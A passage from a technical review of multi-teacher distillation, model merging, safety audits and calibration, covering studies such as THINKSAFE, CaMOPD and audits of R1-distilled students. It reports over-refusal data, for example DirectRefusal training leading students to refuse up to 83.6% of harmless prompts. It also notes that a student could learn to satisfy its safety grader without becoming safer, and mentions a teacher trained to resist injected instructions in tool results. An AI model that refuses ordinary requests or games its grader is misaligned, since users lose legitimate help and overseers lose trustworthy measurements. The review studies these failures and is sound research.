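| Mixed reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
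| Task arithmetic | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Off-policy fine-tuning | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Cascade reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Plain weight average | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

MOPD has the highest average and the most even results, but its lead over mixed reinforcement learning is uncertain. About 60% of that lead comes from software, where the two models solved 252 and 244 of 500 tasks. Each model attempted each task once, and a difference of eight tasks could easily be due to chance. *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) tests two versions of MOPD more carefully, keeping the result for every item and applying McNemar's test. Only one of ten comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, and it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

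Ma and colleagues also report that MOPD needed about 25,000 samples to level off in instruction following and 30,000 in software, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. The MOPD counts exclude training the specialists, which took a further 150,000 to 175,000 samples each. The practical advantage is that teams can train specialists in parallel, and a failed run delays only one of them.

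As a regression suite, the comparison's main weakness is that all five benchmarks belong to the three domains the specialists had trained on. It includes no test of refusals, calibration, long inputs or ordinary conversation. A second round of merging comes closest to testing what happens to a skill left out of training. It used new specialists in mathematics and instruction following but no further training in software. The software score went from 50.4% to 50.2%, a difference of one task. That is reassuring, but the student had just learned software from a specialist, so the result doesn't test a skill that the merge had ignored throughout.

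Another of their experiments shows that a merged student can fail badly in one domain while still scoring well in others. Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger Qwen model that had not come from the same starting checkpoint. Average accuracy in mathematics fell to 48.6%, slightly below the starting checkpoint's 49.9%. With a version of the loss that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, it fell below 1%, yet that student scored 51.2% on software, the highest of the four students compared.

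Other researchers have found a smaller gap between MOPD and other methods. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned off-policy distillation matched MOPD and weight merging recovered most of the gains. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), fine-tuning on specialists' correct answers can also recover most of the gain if the specialists have stayed close to the student. The ranking in the table may therefore depend on how well each method was tuned and how far the specialists had moved from the student.

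Weight merging and distillation can also be combined. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* merges weights and then distills. For models that handle both images and text, the merge alone closed 67% of the gap to the teachers. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) starts with an equal merge and, during distillation, adds more of a specialist's weight changes if the student is lagging in that specialist's domain.

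### Why routing does not keep teachers apart

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, tested whether each teacher affects only its own domain, as one might expect from routing, first with one teacher and then with two. Most of their students were models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. They call a teacher same-origin if it comes from the same base model as the student, and cross-origin if it doesn't.

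A same-origin teacher improved students beyond the domain of their training prompts. Students trained only on mathematics prompts came close to the teacher's level in programming too, and students trained on code or science prompts improved in mathematics. Cross-origin teachers improved students mainly in the domain of the prompts. Broad transfer can also make a student worse. JustRL, a teacher strong in mathematics, was worse at science than its student, and training with it lowered the student's science score below the starting point, whether the prompts were about science or mathematics.

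With two teachers, raising one teacher's share of the prompts pulls the student towards that teacher's performance. Li, Kong and colleagues paired JustRL with a teacher from NVIDIA that was much stronger in science and instruction following, and varied each teacher's share while keeping the total number of prompts fixed. As JustRL's share grew, the student's scores in science, programming and instruction following all fell towards JustRL's lower level, even though JustRL handled only mathematics prompts. The pull was in the same direction when the roles were swapped and JustRL handled only science and instruction prompts. Raising its share still lowered scores in those three areas, and it raised average mathematics accuracy from 21.7% to 22.7%. A one-point change is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern.

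One 7-billion-parameter student had a cross-origin mathematics teacher and a same-origin teacher for science and instructions. Giving the mathematics teacher more of the prompts made the student worse on all four mathematics tests. The science teacher was also excellent at mathematics, and the student was absorbing that ability without seeing any mathematics prompts from that teacher. Extra mathematics data from the less compatible teacher displaced what the student was learning this way.

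Developers adopted MOPD partly to avoid see-saws. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a merge of five specialists, attributes the problem to weight merging and to fine-tuning on one domain after another, and argues that the reverse KL objective reduces interference. Li, Kong and colleagues used the same objective and still found a see-saw. Their results also complicate the advice to use same-origin teachers. Ma and colleagues found that such teachers make training stable, but the same closeness to the student lets a teacher change it outside the assigned domain.

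How much this matters in a large merge is unclear. Li, Kong and colleagues used two teachers at a time and tested mathematics, code, science and instruction following, but not tool use. Ma and colleagues found much more even results with three specialists, but they don't give each specialist's scores outside its own domain, so readers can't tell whether the specialists had anything harmful to transfer. A team can check its own teachers for this by running the whole regression suite on each one before the merge. If a coding specialist has become worse at refusing dangerous requests, the student may become worse too, even if no coding prompt calls for a refusal. Li, Kong and colleagues did not test safety, but they warn developers not to treat routing as a safety boundary.

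*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) proposes having another domain's teacher score the same tokens too. The method strengthens the update where both teachers give a token a higher probability than a shared reference model does, or both give it a lower one, and weakens the update where they disagree. This should reduce conflicts between the teachers, but it can't protect a behaviour that has become worse in both.

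### Recovering general ability after specialization

Developers can also use MOPD to repair a specialist that has lost its general ability. The original model and the specialist both serve as teachers, and the student starts as a copy of the specialist. The original is often an open model whose training data hasn't been released, so other developers don't know which prompts would bring out everything it learned. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, used 10,000 public prompts instead.

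They found that the two teachers worked against each other, which they call counteraction. Training computes a gradient for each teacher's prompts, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change with each weight. Let $g_G$ be the gradient for recovering general ability and $g_D$ the gradient for preserving the domain skill. A small update of size $\eta$ that follows only the general teacher changes the domain loss by about

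$$-\eta\,g_G\cdot g_D$$

When the dot product $g_G\cdot g_D$ is negative, this change is positive, so recovering general ability damages the domain skill. For example, if a model had only two weights and the gradients were (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the dot product would be −5. Adding the gradients would give (1, 2), cancelling most of the correction to the first weight. Chen, Ou and colleagues measured the dot product across all the weights during training, and it was mostly negative for both of their specialists.

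Some of this conflict comes from the set-up. The student starts as an exact copy of the domain teacher, so the domain teacher has nothing to correct until the general teacher has changed the student. The domain teacher's corrections then tend to point back towards the starting point. Negative dot products therefore show that the two updates conflict at that moment, but they don't show that one model can't have both skills.

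Their method, CaMOPD, alternates between the teachers, with three updates for general ability followed by one for the domain. It also drops the answers on which the student already agrees closely with the teacher, and gives extra weight to the remaining general prompts. They tried it on a 4-billion-parameter model for role-play and an 8-billion-parameter model for medicine. General ability is an average over nine benchmarks, including IFEval:

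| Model | Role-play: general | Role-play: domain | Medicine: general | Medicine: domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.4 | 30.9 | 53.4 | 48.1 |
| Specialist (starting checkpoint) | 30.9 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 54.5 |
| Ordinary MOPD | 43.8 | 42.9 | 42.3 | 54.8 |
| CaMOPD | 49.1 | 45.0 | 45.8 | 54.7 |

Both methods preserved the domain skill. CaMOPD recovered 81% of the lost general ability in the role-play model and 39% in the medical one, compared with 57% and 10% for ordinary MOPD. The medical model's IFEval score had fallen from 84.7 to 49.0 during specialization, and CaMOPD raised it only to 59.9.

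The experiments support the method as a whole more than they support the counteraction explanation. Chen, Ou and colleagues removed the three parts of CaMOPD one at a time. With the other two parts gone, replacing the alternating updates with mixed ones lowered general ability by 0.4 points in role-play and 1.4 in medicine. In role-play, even the version without the three parts scored 46.1, well above ordinary MOPD. That version used three general prompts for every domain prompt, so the balance of the data may explain much of the gain.

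The averages also obscure a loss in creative writing. On a creative-writing test scored by a judge model, the medical specialist scored 36.4, almost the same as the original model's 36.5, but after CaMOPD it scored 31.8, a drop of 4.6 points. Its general average rose by 4.8 points during the same training, which was meant to restore general ability.

### What developers report about their merges

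Recent merges involve many specialists. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) more than ten. Ma and colleagues give results for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi. The table shows how far the published merge results for Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiMo-V2-Flash cover the five behaviours. Each pair of numbers gives the scores before and after the merge.

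| Behaviour | MiMo-V2-Flash | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | IFBench: 55.4 → 66.7 | IFBench: 78.4 → 81.7; Multi-Challenge, a multi-turn test: 60.3 → 63.8 |
| Safety | No result | No result |
| Calibration | No result | No direct measure; avoiding made-up answers: 46.3 → 78.7 |
| Long context | No result | No result |
| Agent reliability | Success rates only; SWE-bench Verified: 67.8 → 73.4 | Success rates only; SWE-bench Verified: 65.8 → 71.7 |

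Every score in the table rose from the starting checkpoint, but Ma and colleagues describe two of the MiMo results as regressions because the student finished below its teacher. On IFBench, the student gained 11.3 points over the checkpoint and finished 2.2 below the teacher. On SWE-bench Verified, it gained 5.6 points and finished 0.8 below.

The missing safety results for Nemotron are surprising because one of its teachers was a safety specialist. NVIDIA had trained that teacher to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents and other tool results, and had built an automatic check for whether an attack succeeded. The merge table doesn't show whether the student kept that resistance. The large gain in avoiding made-up answers is also hard to interpret without the corresponding accuracy score, since a model can avoid errors by declining to answer questions it would have got right.

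For prompts that test behaviours with no specialist, NVIDIA uses a frozen copy of the student from before the merge as the teacher. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a later version, which assigns 10% of the training to this frozen copy and the rest to four specialists. The frozen copy has no effect while the student still matches it, but pulls the student back once the student starts to drift. This is a sensible safeguard, although it depends on someone thinking to include the right prompts.

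*Nemotron 3 Ultra* also reports a short round of fine-tuning on some of the teachers' data before the merge. The score on office tasks was 46.7 with this step and 35.3 without it. NVIDIA says the step caused minimal regression in unrelated domains, which the merge then repaired. The published comparison doesn't test that claim, because it covers only office work, web search and difficult academic questions, all areas with a specialist.

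### Average, worst domain and share of gain retained

A loss can go unnoticed because of how a team summarizes the results of a merge. In the following invented example, a student has five teachers, and scores are percentages. Before the merge, the team set a non-inferiority margin of 2 points for every domain.

| Domain | Starting checkpoint | Teacher | Student | Change | Share of teacher's gain retained |
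|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 70 | 68 | +18 | 90% |
| Programming | 55 | 70 | 67 | +12 | 80% |
| Tool use | 40 | 60 | 56 | +16 | 80% |
| Instruction following | 80 | 84 | 83 | +3 | 75% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 95 | 96 | 90 | −5 | −500% |
| Average | 64 | 76 | 72.8 | +8.8 | −35% |

The average rises by 8.8 points, but the worst domain falls by 5. If the 95% interval for that change runs from −6.8 to −3.2, even the smallest loss in that range exceeds the margin. The student now complies with 10% of harmful requests instead of 5%, and no gain in mathematics makes up for that.

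The share of gain retained reveals the problem, but misleadingly. The safety teacher improved by only one point, so dividing by its gain turns a 5-point loss into −500%. Dividing the student's total gain by the teachers' total gain instead gives 44/60, or 73%, which hides the loss. The share is undefined for a teacher that did not improve. This is a serious problem for a regression suite, because many of its tests cover behaviour that was already good and only needs to stay that way.

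Published figures for the share of a teacher's gain that a student retains can also make small differences look large. NVIDIA reports that its student retained 173% of its teacher's gain on a test of command-line work and 17% on a set of very hard academic questions. On the command-line test, the teacher had gained 5.5 points and the student 9.5, so 173% represents only four extra points. *Train4Merge* (2026) compares students of two groups of teachers, one trained with reinforcement learning and one with supervised fine-tuning. The students' average scores were close, at 60.04% and 58.97%, but the shares of gain retained were 138% and 85%.

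Of these summaries, the result in the worst domain is the best for deciding whether to release a model, although it exaggerates losses when there are many noisy tests. If none of five domains has really changed and each measurement of change has a standard error of 1.5 points, the worst of the five will still show a drop of about 1.7 points on average. A team should therefore compare each domain's interval with the margin for that domain instead of reacting to the lowest score. The share retained is useful for judging how well the merge transferred a skill, if the teacher clearly improved at it.

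## Safety in before-and-after audits of released models

The published merge results for Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiMo-V2-Flash contain no safety scores, and such gaps are common. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) checked whether developers' reports covered six kinds of trustworthy behaviour, from refusing harmful requests to protecting personal data. The reports on Qwen3, DeepScaleR and s1 covered none. Outside researchers therefore audit models after release. They give the same prompts to a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, and to an instruction-tuned model of similar size from the same family, then compare the replies.

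Audits cover models that people download, but the auditor does not control how they were trained. The two models in a pair can differ in their starting checkpoint, the amount and source of their data, and how much safety training they had, so a difference in safety between them has several possible causes.

### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. An audit has to report it together with over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, because the easiest way to reduce one is to let the other increase.

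In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied several published safety-training methods to the same distilled students. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Harmful compliance is averaged over three sets of harmful prompts. Over-refusal is measured on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones (for example, asking how to kill a computer process).

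| Safety training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the released student) | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| DirectRefusal | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| SafeChain | 44.4% | 1.6% | 64.1% |
| STAR-1 | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

DirectRefusal trains a model to refuse harmful prompts immediately, after a fixed line of thinking. It more than halved harmful compliance, but the student then refused half of the harmless prompts. The same training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's over-refusal from 1.2% to 43.6%. An audit that measured only harmful compliance would rank DirectRefusal above ThinkSafe, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, although few users would accept a model that refuses so many harmless prompts.

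Averaging harmful compliance and over-refusal into one score can hide a large increase in one of them. The main safety score in the same paper is the plain mean of the three harmful-compliance rates and the over-refusal rate, so lower is better. On the smallest Qwen3 model, DirectRefusal improved this score from 48.2% to 43.9% even though over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 83.6%. Small differences in over-refusal also need care, as with any rare failure. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so the gap between 0.4% and 1.6% is three prompts.

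### Six dimensions and three training routes

Kini and colleagues audited reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, grouped by how they were trained: models fine-tuned on reasoning traces (written-out solutions), models trained by reinforcement learning, and students that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Reasoning improved, with accuracy on one mathematics test rising from 49.8% to 70.8%, but the safety score, which is 100% minus harmful compliance, fell from 80% to 20%.

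That safety figure comes from the distilled students, but most of the other figures in the paper's headline chart come from different routes. No single model showed all six declines at the sizes shown in the chart. The last column below gives the distilled students' results on every dimension. Its news figure is an average of the published results for each model.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned models | Headline figure and its route | Distilled students |
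|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 80% | 20% (distillation) | 20% |
| Toxicity of continued text | 17.7% | 41.9% (fine-tuning) | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped replies | 4.9% | 14.4% (reinforcement learning) | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 25.7% (fine-tuning) | 52.5% |
| Exact answers to 2023 news questions | 6.3% | 0% (fine-tuning) | 0.7% |
| Personal data leaked despite protective examples | 22.4% | 82.7% (fine-tuning) | 5.1% |

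The distilled students leaked far less private information than the instruction-tuned models, which is the opposite of what the headline chart would suggest about them. Their average toxicity also stayed close to the baseline.

The averages also compare unequal groups. The 17.7% baseline for toxicity covers five instruction-tuned models, but only three of them have a fine-tuned counterpart. Those three average 24.0%, so the like-for-like rise is 18 points instead of 24. For the distilled students, the like-for-like change is only 0.3 points because large changes cancel out. Toxicity rose by about 11 points in both the smallest Qwen student and the Llama student, and fell by 17 and 5 points in the two larger Qwen students. The stereotyping average depends even more on one model. The 1.5-billion-parameter student gave stereotyped replies to 39% of neutral prompts, while the other three did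 so for between 0% and 2%.

The change in toxicity also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a model. Each model continued about 1,200 offensive openings under instructions that were neutral, told it to be offensive, or told it to avoid offence. The 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 33%, 57% and 28% respectively, and its fine-tuned counterpart scored 41%, 47% and 41%. The fine-tuned model was more toxic than the original when told to avoid offence and less toxic when told to be offensive. It had largely stopped responding to the system prompt, so the result reflects a loss of instruction following as much as a rise in toxicity.

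### Refusals that may be formatting failures

One question in the audit is whether it was wrong to tell a scared little brother that the dentist would hurt. Kini and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models refused to answer short moral questions like this one 83% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned models. They interpret this as badly calibrated refusal, but several details suggest that many of the fine-tuned models answered in a form the scoring program did not recognize.

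The test accepts only "wrong" or "not wrong" as an answer. The smallest fine-tuned model was scored as refusing every question when given no examples and none when given five. Examples can weaken a genuine refusal, but a drop from 100% to zero more likely means that the model learned the required format from them. On the news questions, none of the three fine-tuned models gave an exact answer, yet 6% to 10% of their outputs contained the right one. The 7-billion-parameter model supposedly refused 72% of the harmless moral questions, but it refused only 0.1% of direct requests for someone's personal details.

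Results from Lee and colleagues add to the doubt. By the audit's count, the smallest R1-distilled student refused about half of the moral questions, but it refused none of the prompts in XSTest, which is designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

Token limits may account for some of the rest. The 7-billion-parameter distilled student refused 16% of moral questions one or two sentences long and 88% of those several paragraphs long. Longer questions tend to produce longer reasoning, which is more likely to hit the limit. Adding five examples, which also lengthens the prompt, raised this student's refusal rate on the short questions to 68%, so an unfamiliar format can't be the whole explanation. Transcripts, with a count of the answers that broke off, would show whether the limit was responsible.

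Unreadable answers also affect the accuracy figures, because the score covers only the questions a model answered. The 25.7% for moral judgements comes from two models that each answered about a quarter of the questions, while the third answered none and has no score. However, these faults can't easily explain the fall in the safety score. A garbled or unfinished reply is less likely to count as carrying out a harmful request, so it would tend to make a model look safer.

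### What the distilled students started from

The problem with the safety score is its baseline. DeepSeek's documentation names the starting checkpoint of each student, and for most of them it was not the model in the audit:

| R1-distilled student | Starting checkpoint | Comparison model in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
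| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | None |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | None |

The first five students started from base models, which had not had the post-training that teaches an assistant to refuse. If one carries out a harmful request that its instruction-tuned sibling declines, it may never have learned to decline it. The fall from 80% to 20% is therefore evidence that the students lack safety training, and it can't show that distillation eroded any. The difference matters just as much to someone choosing between the two models, whatever its cause, but the developer needs to add safety training instead of protecting what was already there.

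The 70B student could show a loss of safety, because it started from a model that had completed post-training. Kini and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models of that size, so their audit doesn't show whether it fares any better. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) places the R1-distilled models among the three most vulnerable of thirteen open families and reports that they were consistently less safe than their base models. Those scores take the worst result across several kinds of attack, so they don't measure safety in ordinary use.

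The audit's comparison for reinforcement learning has a similar flaw. Developers made DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, two small models for mathematics and code, by further training the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled student with reinforcement learning. The student scored 23.3% for toxicity, DeepScaleR 23.6% and DeepCoder 23.9%, so toxicity hardly changed during this training. The audit instead compares both models with the instruction-tuned Qwen model, which scored 11.9%, and Kini and colleagues conclude from the similar rises that this kind of reinforcement learning is itself responsible.

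The fine-tuned models, known as s1.1, offer a fairer comparison because they started from instruction-tuned Qwen models. Their training text came from R1, so they were also distilled off-policy, although the audit classifies them under a different training method. The audit gives no safety score for them, so its best evidence of erosion is the privacy test, in which the prompt contains several people's contact details and three examples of refusing to reveal them. The leak rate rose from 42% to 88% in the smallest model, from 10% to 85% in the middle one and from 43% to 76% in the largest.

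These increases are large, and a leak is easier to recognize than a refusal, but the increases may be overstated. Kini and colleagues scored only final outputs, but if some of these models' reasoning slipped into the scored text, any address repeated there would have counted as a leak. Stray reasoning would also explain why no news answer matched exactly.

### KL divergence as a warning sign

Kini and colleagues suggest that safety declines when training moves a model far from its instruction-tuned counterpart. They measured the distance as the KL divergence over whole replies sampled from the reasoning model. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter models under ordinary system prompts, with the effect of instruction tuning itself for comparison:

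| Prompts | Base to instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned to DeepScaleR | Instruction-tuned to distilled | Instruction-tuned to s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 13.4 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 294.3 |
| Moral questions | 8.6 | 19.3 | 26.6 | 409.6 |
| Offensive openings | 23.4 | 345.7 | 357.4 | 474.2 |

The s1.1 model had the largest divergence on every set, the highest toxicity, and the largest number of apparent refusals. That fits the hypothesis, but three models are too few to establish a correlation, and two of them are closely related.

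Another complication is that whole-reply divergence grows with length, because it adds up the differences at every token. An average of 0.1 per token gives 5 for a reply of 50 tokens and 300 for one of 3,000. Kini and colleagues point out that reasoning models write much longer replies. Dividing by length would help to distinguish a model that has changed its behaviour from one that merely writes more.

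Low divergence is not reassuring either. On news questions, the distilled student's divergence was slightly smaller than the change instruction tuning had caused. Yet the student declined to answer 13% of questions about events after its training data ended, down from 29%, which the audit counts as a decline in trustworthiness. Divergence also doesn't distinguish improvement from decline, since teaching a model to refuse increases its divergence from the starting model too. Kini and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic, not causal. That seems right, and it agrees with the weak correlation Chen and colleagues found between divergence and forgetting.

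### Distilling refusals from a safer teacher

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copying a safe teacher's refusals makes a student safer, as one might expect if missing safety training is the problem. They trained three smaller models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. All three had already completed post-training, so the baseline here is the actual starting checkpoint. They then tested the models on a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, on which the teacher complied 3.1% of the time.

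| Student | Harmful compliance before | After all the teacher's answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Harmful compliance rose in all three students. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, and the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, while the one for Llama could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.73). Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

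Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the content of the teacher's answers. A model that sorted the answers classed about 57% as simple refusals and another 33% as "boundary" answers, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. A small student may learn from the boundary answers to engage with dangerous topics without learning where the teacher stops. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than before training. Gemma still became less safe, though not as much as when it was trained on all the answers.

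This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because removing the other answers also made the training set smaller. Training on a random sample of the same size would show how much of the improvement came from the type of answer. The result also needs an over-refusal test, since a student trained only on harmful prompts and flat refusals could learn to refuse anything that sounds sensitive.

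The training also lowered arithmetic accuracy on GSM8K, from 70.4% to 62.6% for Llama, 60.6% to 53.0% for Gemma and 92.1% to 87.5% for Qwen. With simple refusals only, the scores were 61.5%, 55.3% and 87.7%, so changing the refusal data made little difference to arithmetic. Neither training set contained ordinary requests. Including some might have helped preserve accuracy.

Part of Qwen's increase in unsafe replies is less worrying, because it came from the model getting better at Swahili, a language missing from the training data. Before training, 87% of its Swahili replies were meaningless or irrelevant, and the grader counted these as invalid. After training, the share of invalid replies fell by about ten percentage points and the share of unsafe replies rose by a similar amount, because some of the newly coherent replies were harmful. A model that can't understand a request will look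 safe on it, so an audit should report invalid replies separately from refusals.

The grader, GPT-4o, was also somewhat stricter than people. In a sample of 300 replies, it judged 150 unsafe, while human reviewers judged 136 unsafe. The same grader marked the models before and after training, so strictness alone can't explain the increase in Gemma. If the grader was stricter about one style of reply than another, that would matter more for a change as small as Qwen's.

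Results with SafeChain show that distilling from more than one teacher can make a student less safe. SafeChain trains students on R1's reasoning and answers after a filter has removed the unsafe ones. Lee and colleagues found that this training made R1-distilled students slightly safer but some Qwen3 models less safe. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's compliance with one set of harmful prompts rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. Copying R1 may have replaced that model's existing caution with a weaker form.

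### Safety data that the student writes itself

ThinkSafe uses no outside teacher. A frozen copy of the student receives each harmful prompt with an instruction to refuse, and writes its reasoning and answer. It answers harmless prompts without that instruction. A separate safety guard model discards answers it judges unsafe, and the student trains on the rest without the instruction. Because the set of answers is fixed, this self-distillation is off-policy once the student begins to change.

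The argument for it resembles the one in *RL's Razor*: a student changes least if it keeps its own acceptable answers in their original proportions. A teacher whose safe answers look different causes extra divergence. But the instruction to refuse also alters the student's answers, so ThinkSafe has a cost of its own. Lee and colleagues write the teacher's average divergence minus ThinkSafe's as

$$(1-\lambda)G_b+\lambda G_h-\lambda H$$

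Here $\lambda$ is the share of harmful prompts, $G_b$ and $G_h$ are the extra divergence caused by the teacher on harmless and harmful prompts, and $H$ is the extra divergence caused by the instruction. ThinkSafe changes the student less whenever the result is positive. If half the prompts are harmful, the invented values $G_b = 0.4$, $G_h = 0.6$ and $H = 0.3$ give a result of 0.35. A large enough $H$ would make the result negative, so ThinkSafe's advantage is not guaranteed and the condition needs to be checked.

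The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the best result. Its average harmful compliance fell from 29.8% to 5.8%, while over-refusal rose only from 0.8% to 2.8% and reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Training on data from an unfamiliar source hurt reasoning much more. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on safety data from an R1-distilled student of about the same size.

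The instruction to refuse was essential. In one comparison, the student answered each prompt five times without the instruction, and the researchers kept a prompt only if the guard accepted all five answers. A prompt that the student handles safely half the time has a $0.5^5$, or about 3%, chance of passing this filter. The training set therefore consisted mostly of prompts the student already handled well, and the overall safety score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose slightly from 19.6% to 21.3%, where lower is safer. With the instruction, it fell to 4.5%.

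ThinkSafe depends on the student already being able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues warn that models without earlier safety training may lack this ability, and their results are consistent with the warning. ThinkSafe cut harmful compliance by 40% to 81% in the Qwen3 models and by 17% to 52% in the R1-distilled students, most of which started from checkpoints without such training. The two families also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

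There is also a weakness in the grading. The guard that chose the training answers, Llama Guard 3, also judged harmful compliance in the tests. A student could learn what this guard accepts without becoming equally safe by another standard, so a different grader should repeat the measurement. (A different model did mark the over-refusal test.)

On the smallest Qwen3 model, Lee and colleagues also tried on-policy self-distillation, in which only the teacher saw the instruction to refuse. Lower safety scores are better:

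| Training | Safety score | Reasoning accuracy | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |

On-policy self-distillation made this student safer without weakening its reasoning. The method that used less compute came close, and did better on safety once an extra term kept the student near its original behaviour on harmless prompts. The comparison covers only one very small model and single requests, so it can't show how an agent would behave over a long task or whether it would stay within its authorization.

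### Transferring safety that survives later training

A safe student may lose its safety when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested whether distillation can pass on resistance to this loss. Their teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers built safety into its pre-training by rewriting risky web pages with safer context and turning the worst into examples of refusal. SafeLM keeps its safety well under later training but is weak at other tasks.

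The main student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. The researchers distilled SafeLM into it on-policy, with prompts from SafeLM's safety data. They then gave this student and an undistilled copy the same safety post-training, fine-tuned both on grade-school mathematics, and measured how much harmful compliance rose under attack. It rose by 11.6 points in the undistilled copy and by 5.0 in the distilled student.

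The increase in the undistilled copy is clearer evidence of erosion than the R1 audits provide, because it was measured in the same model before and after the mathematics training, which contained nothing harmful. That training was ordinary fine-tuning, not distillation, but a student distilled on mathematics alone could run the same risk.

The distilled student also avoided most of its teacher's weakness on general tests, averaging 48.2% across knowledge, common sense and mathematics against SafeLM's 27.4%. Shang and colleagues report that the transfer worked best on-policy and needed a teacher whose pre-training included safety. It also helped Llama students with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are larger than the teacher. None of the three general tests measures over-refusal, so they can't show whether the students also learned to refuse harmless requests.

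## Calibration: measures and training experiments

A safe student model declines requests that would cause harm, and a reliable one also withholds its answer, or at least warns the user, when it is likely to be wrong. Distillation can make a student worse at this even while it improves the answers, and users who can't check the answers may never notice.

### Three signs of confidence

Evaluators can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability of the letter the model picks. Confidence in longer answers is harder to measure, because the product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer grows. Many commercial services don't release these probabilities.

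The alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models choose one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", each with a range of probabilities attached. This works with any model. But a model generates its stated confidence in the same way as the rest of its text, so training can change the confidence it states without changing how well it recognizes its mistakes.

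A model can also show doubt by abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that refrains from directly answering the question as abstention, including saying "I don't know" or pointing out a false premise or a missing fact. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without stating the dog's weight.

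These signs can conflict. A student might give its answer a probability of 60%, state a confidence of 95%, and never abstain. An evaluator should therefore say which sign a result refers to.

### Measuring confidence

Let $c_i$ be a model's confidence in answer $i$, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), evaluators sort $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence. They then average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

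$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

The Brier score needs no bins:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i(c_i-r_i)^2$$

Neither measure shows whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. The overconfidence gap does, because it keeps the sign:

$$\mathrm{Gap}=\frac1N\sum_i c_i-\frac1N\sum_i r_i$$

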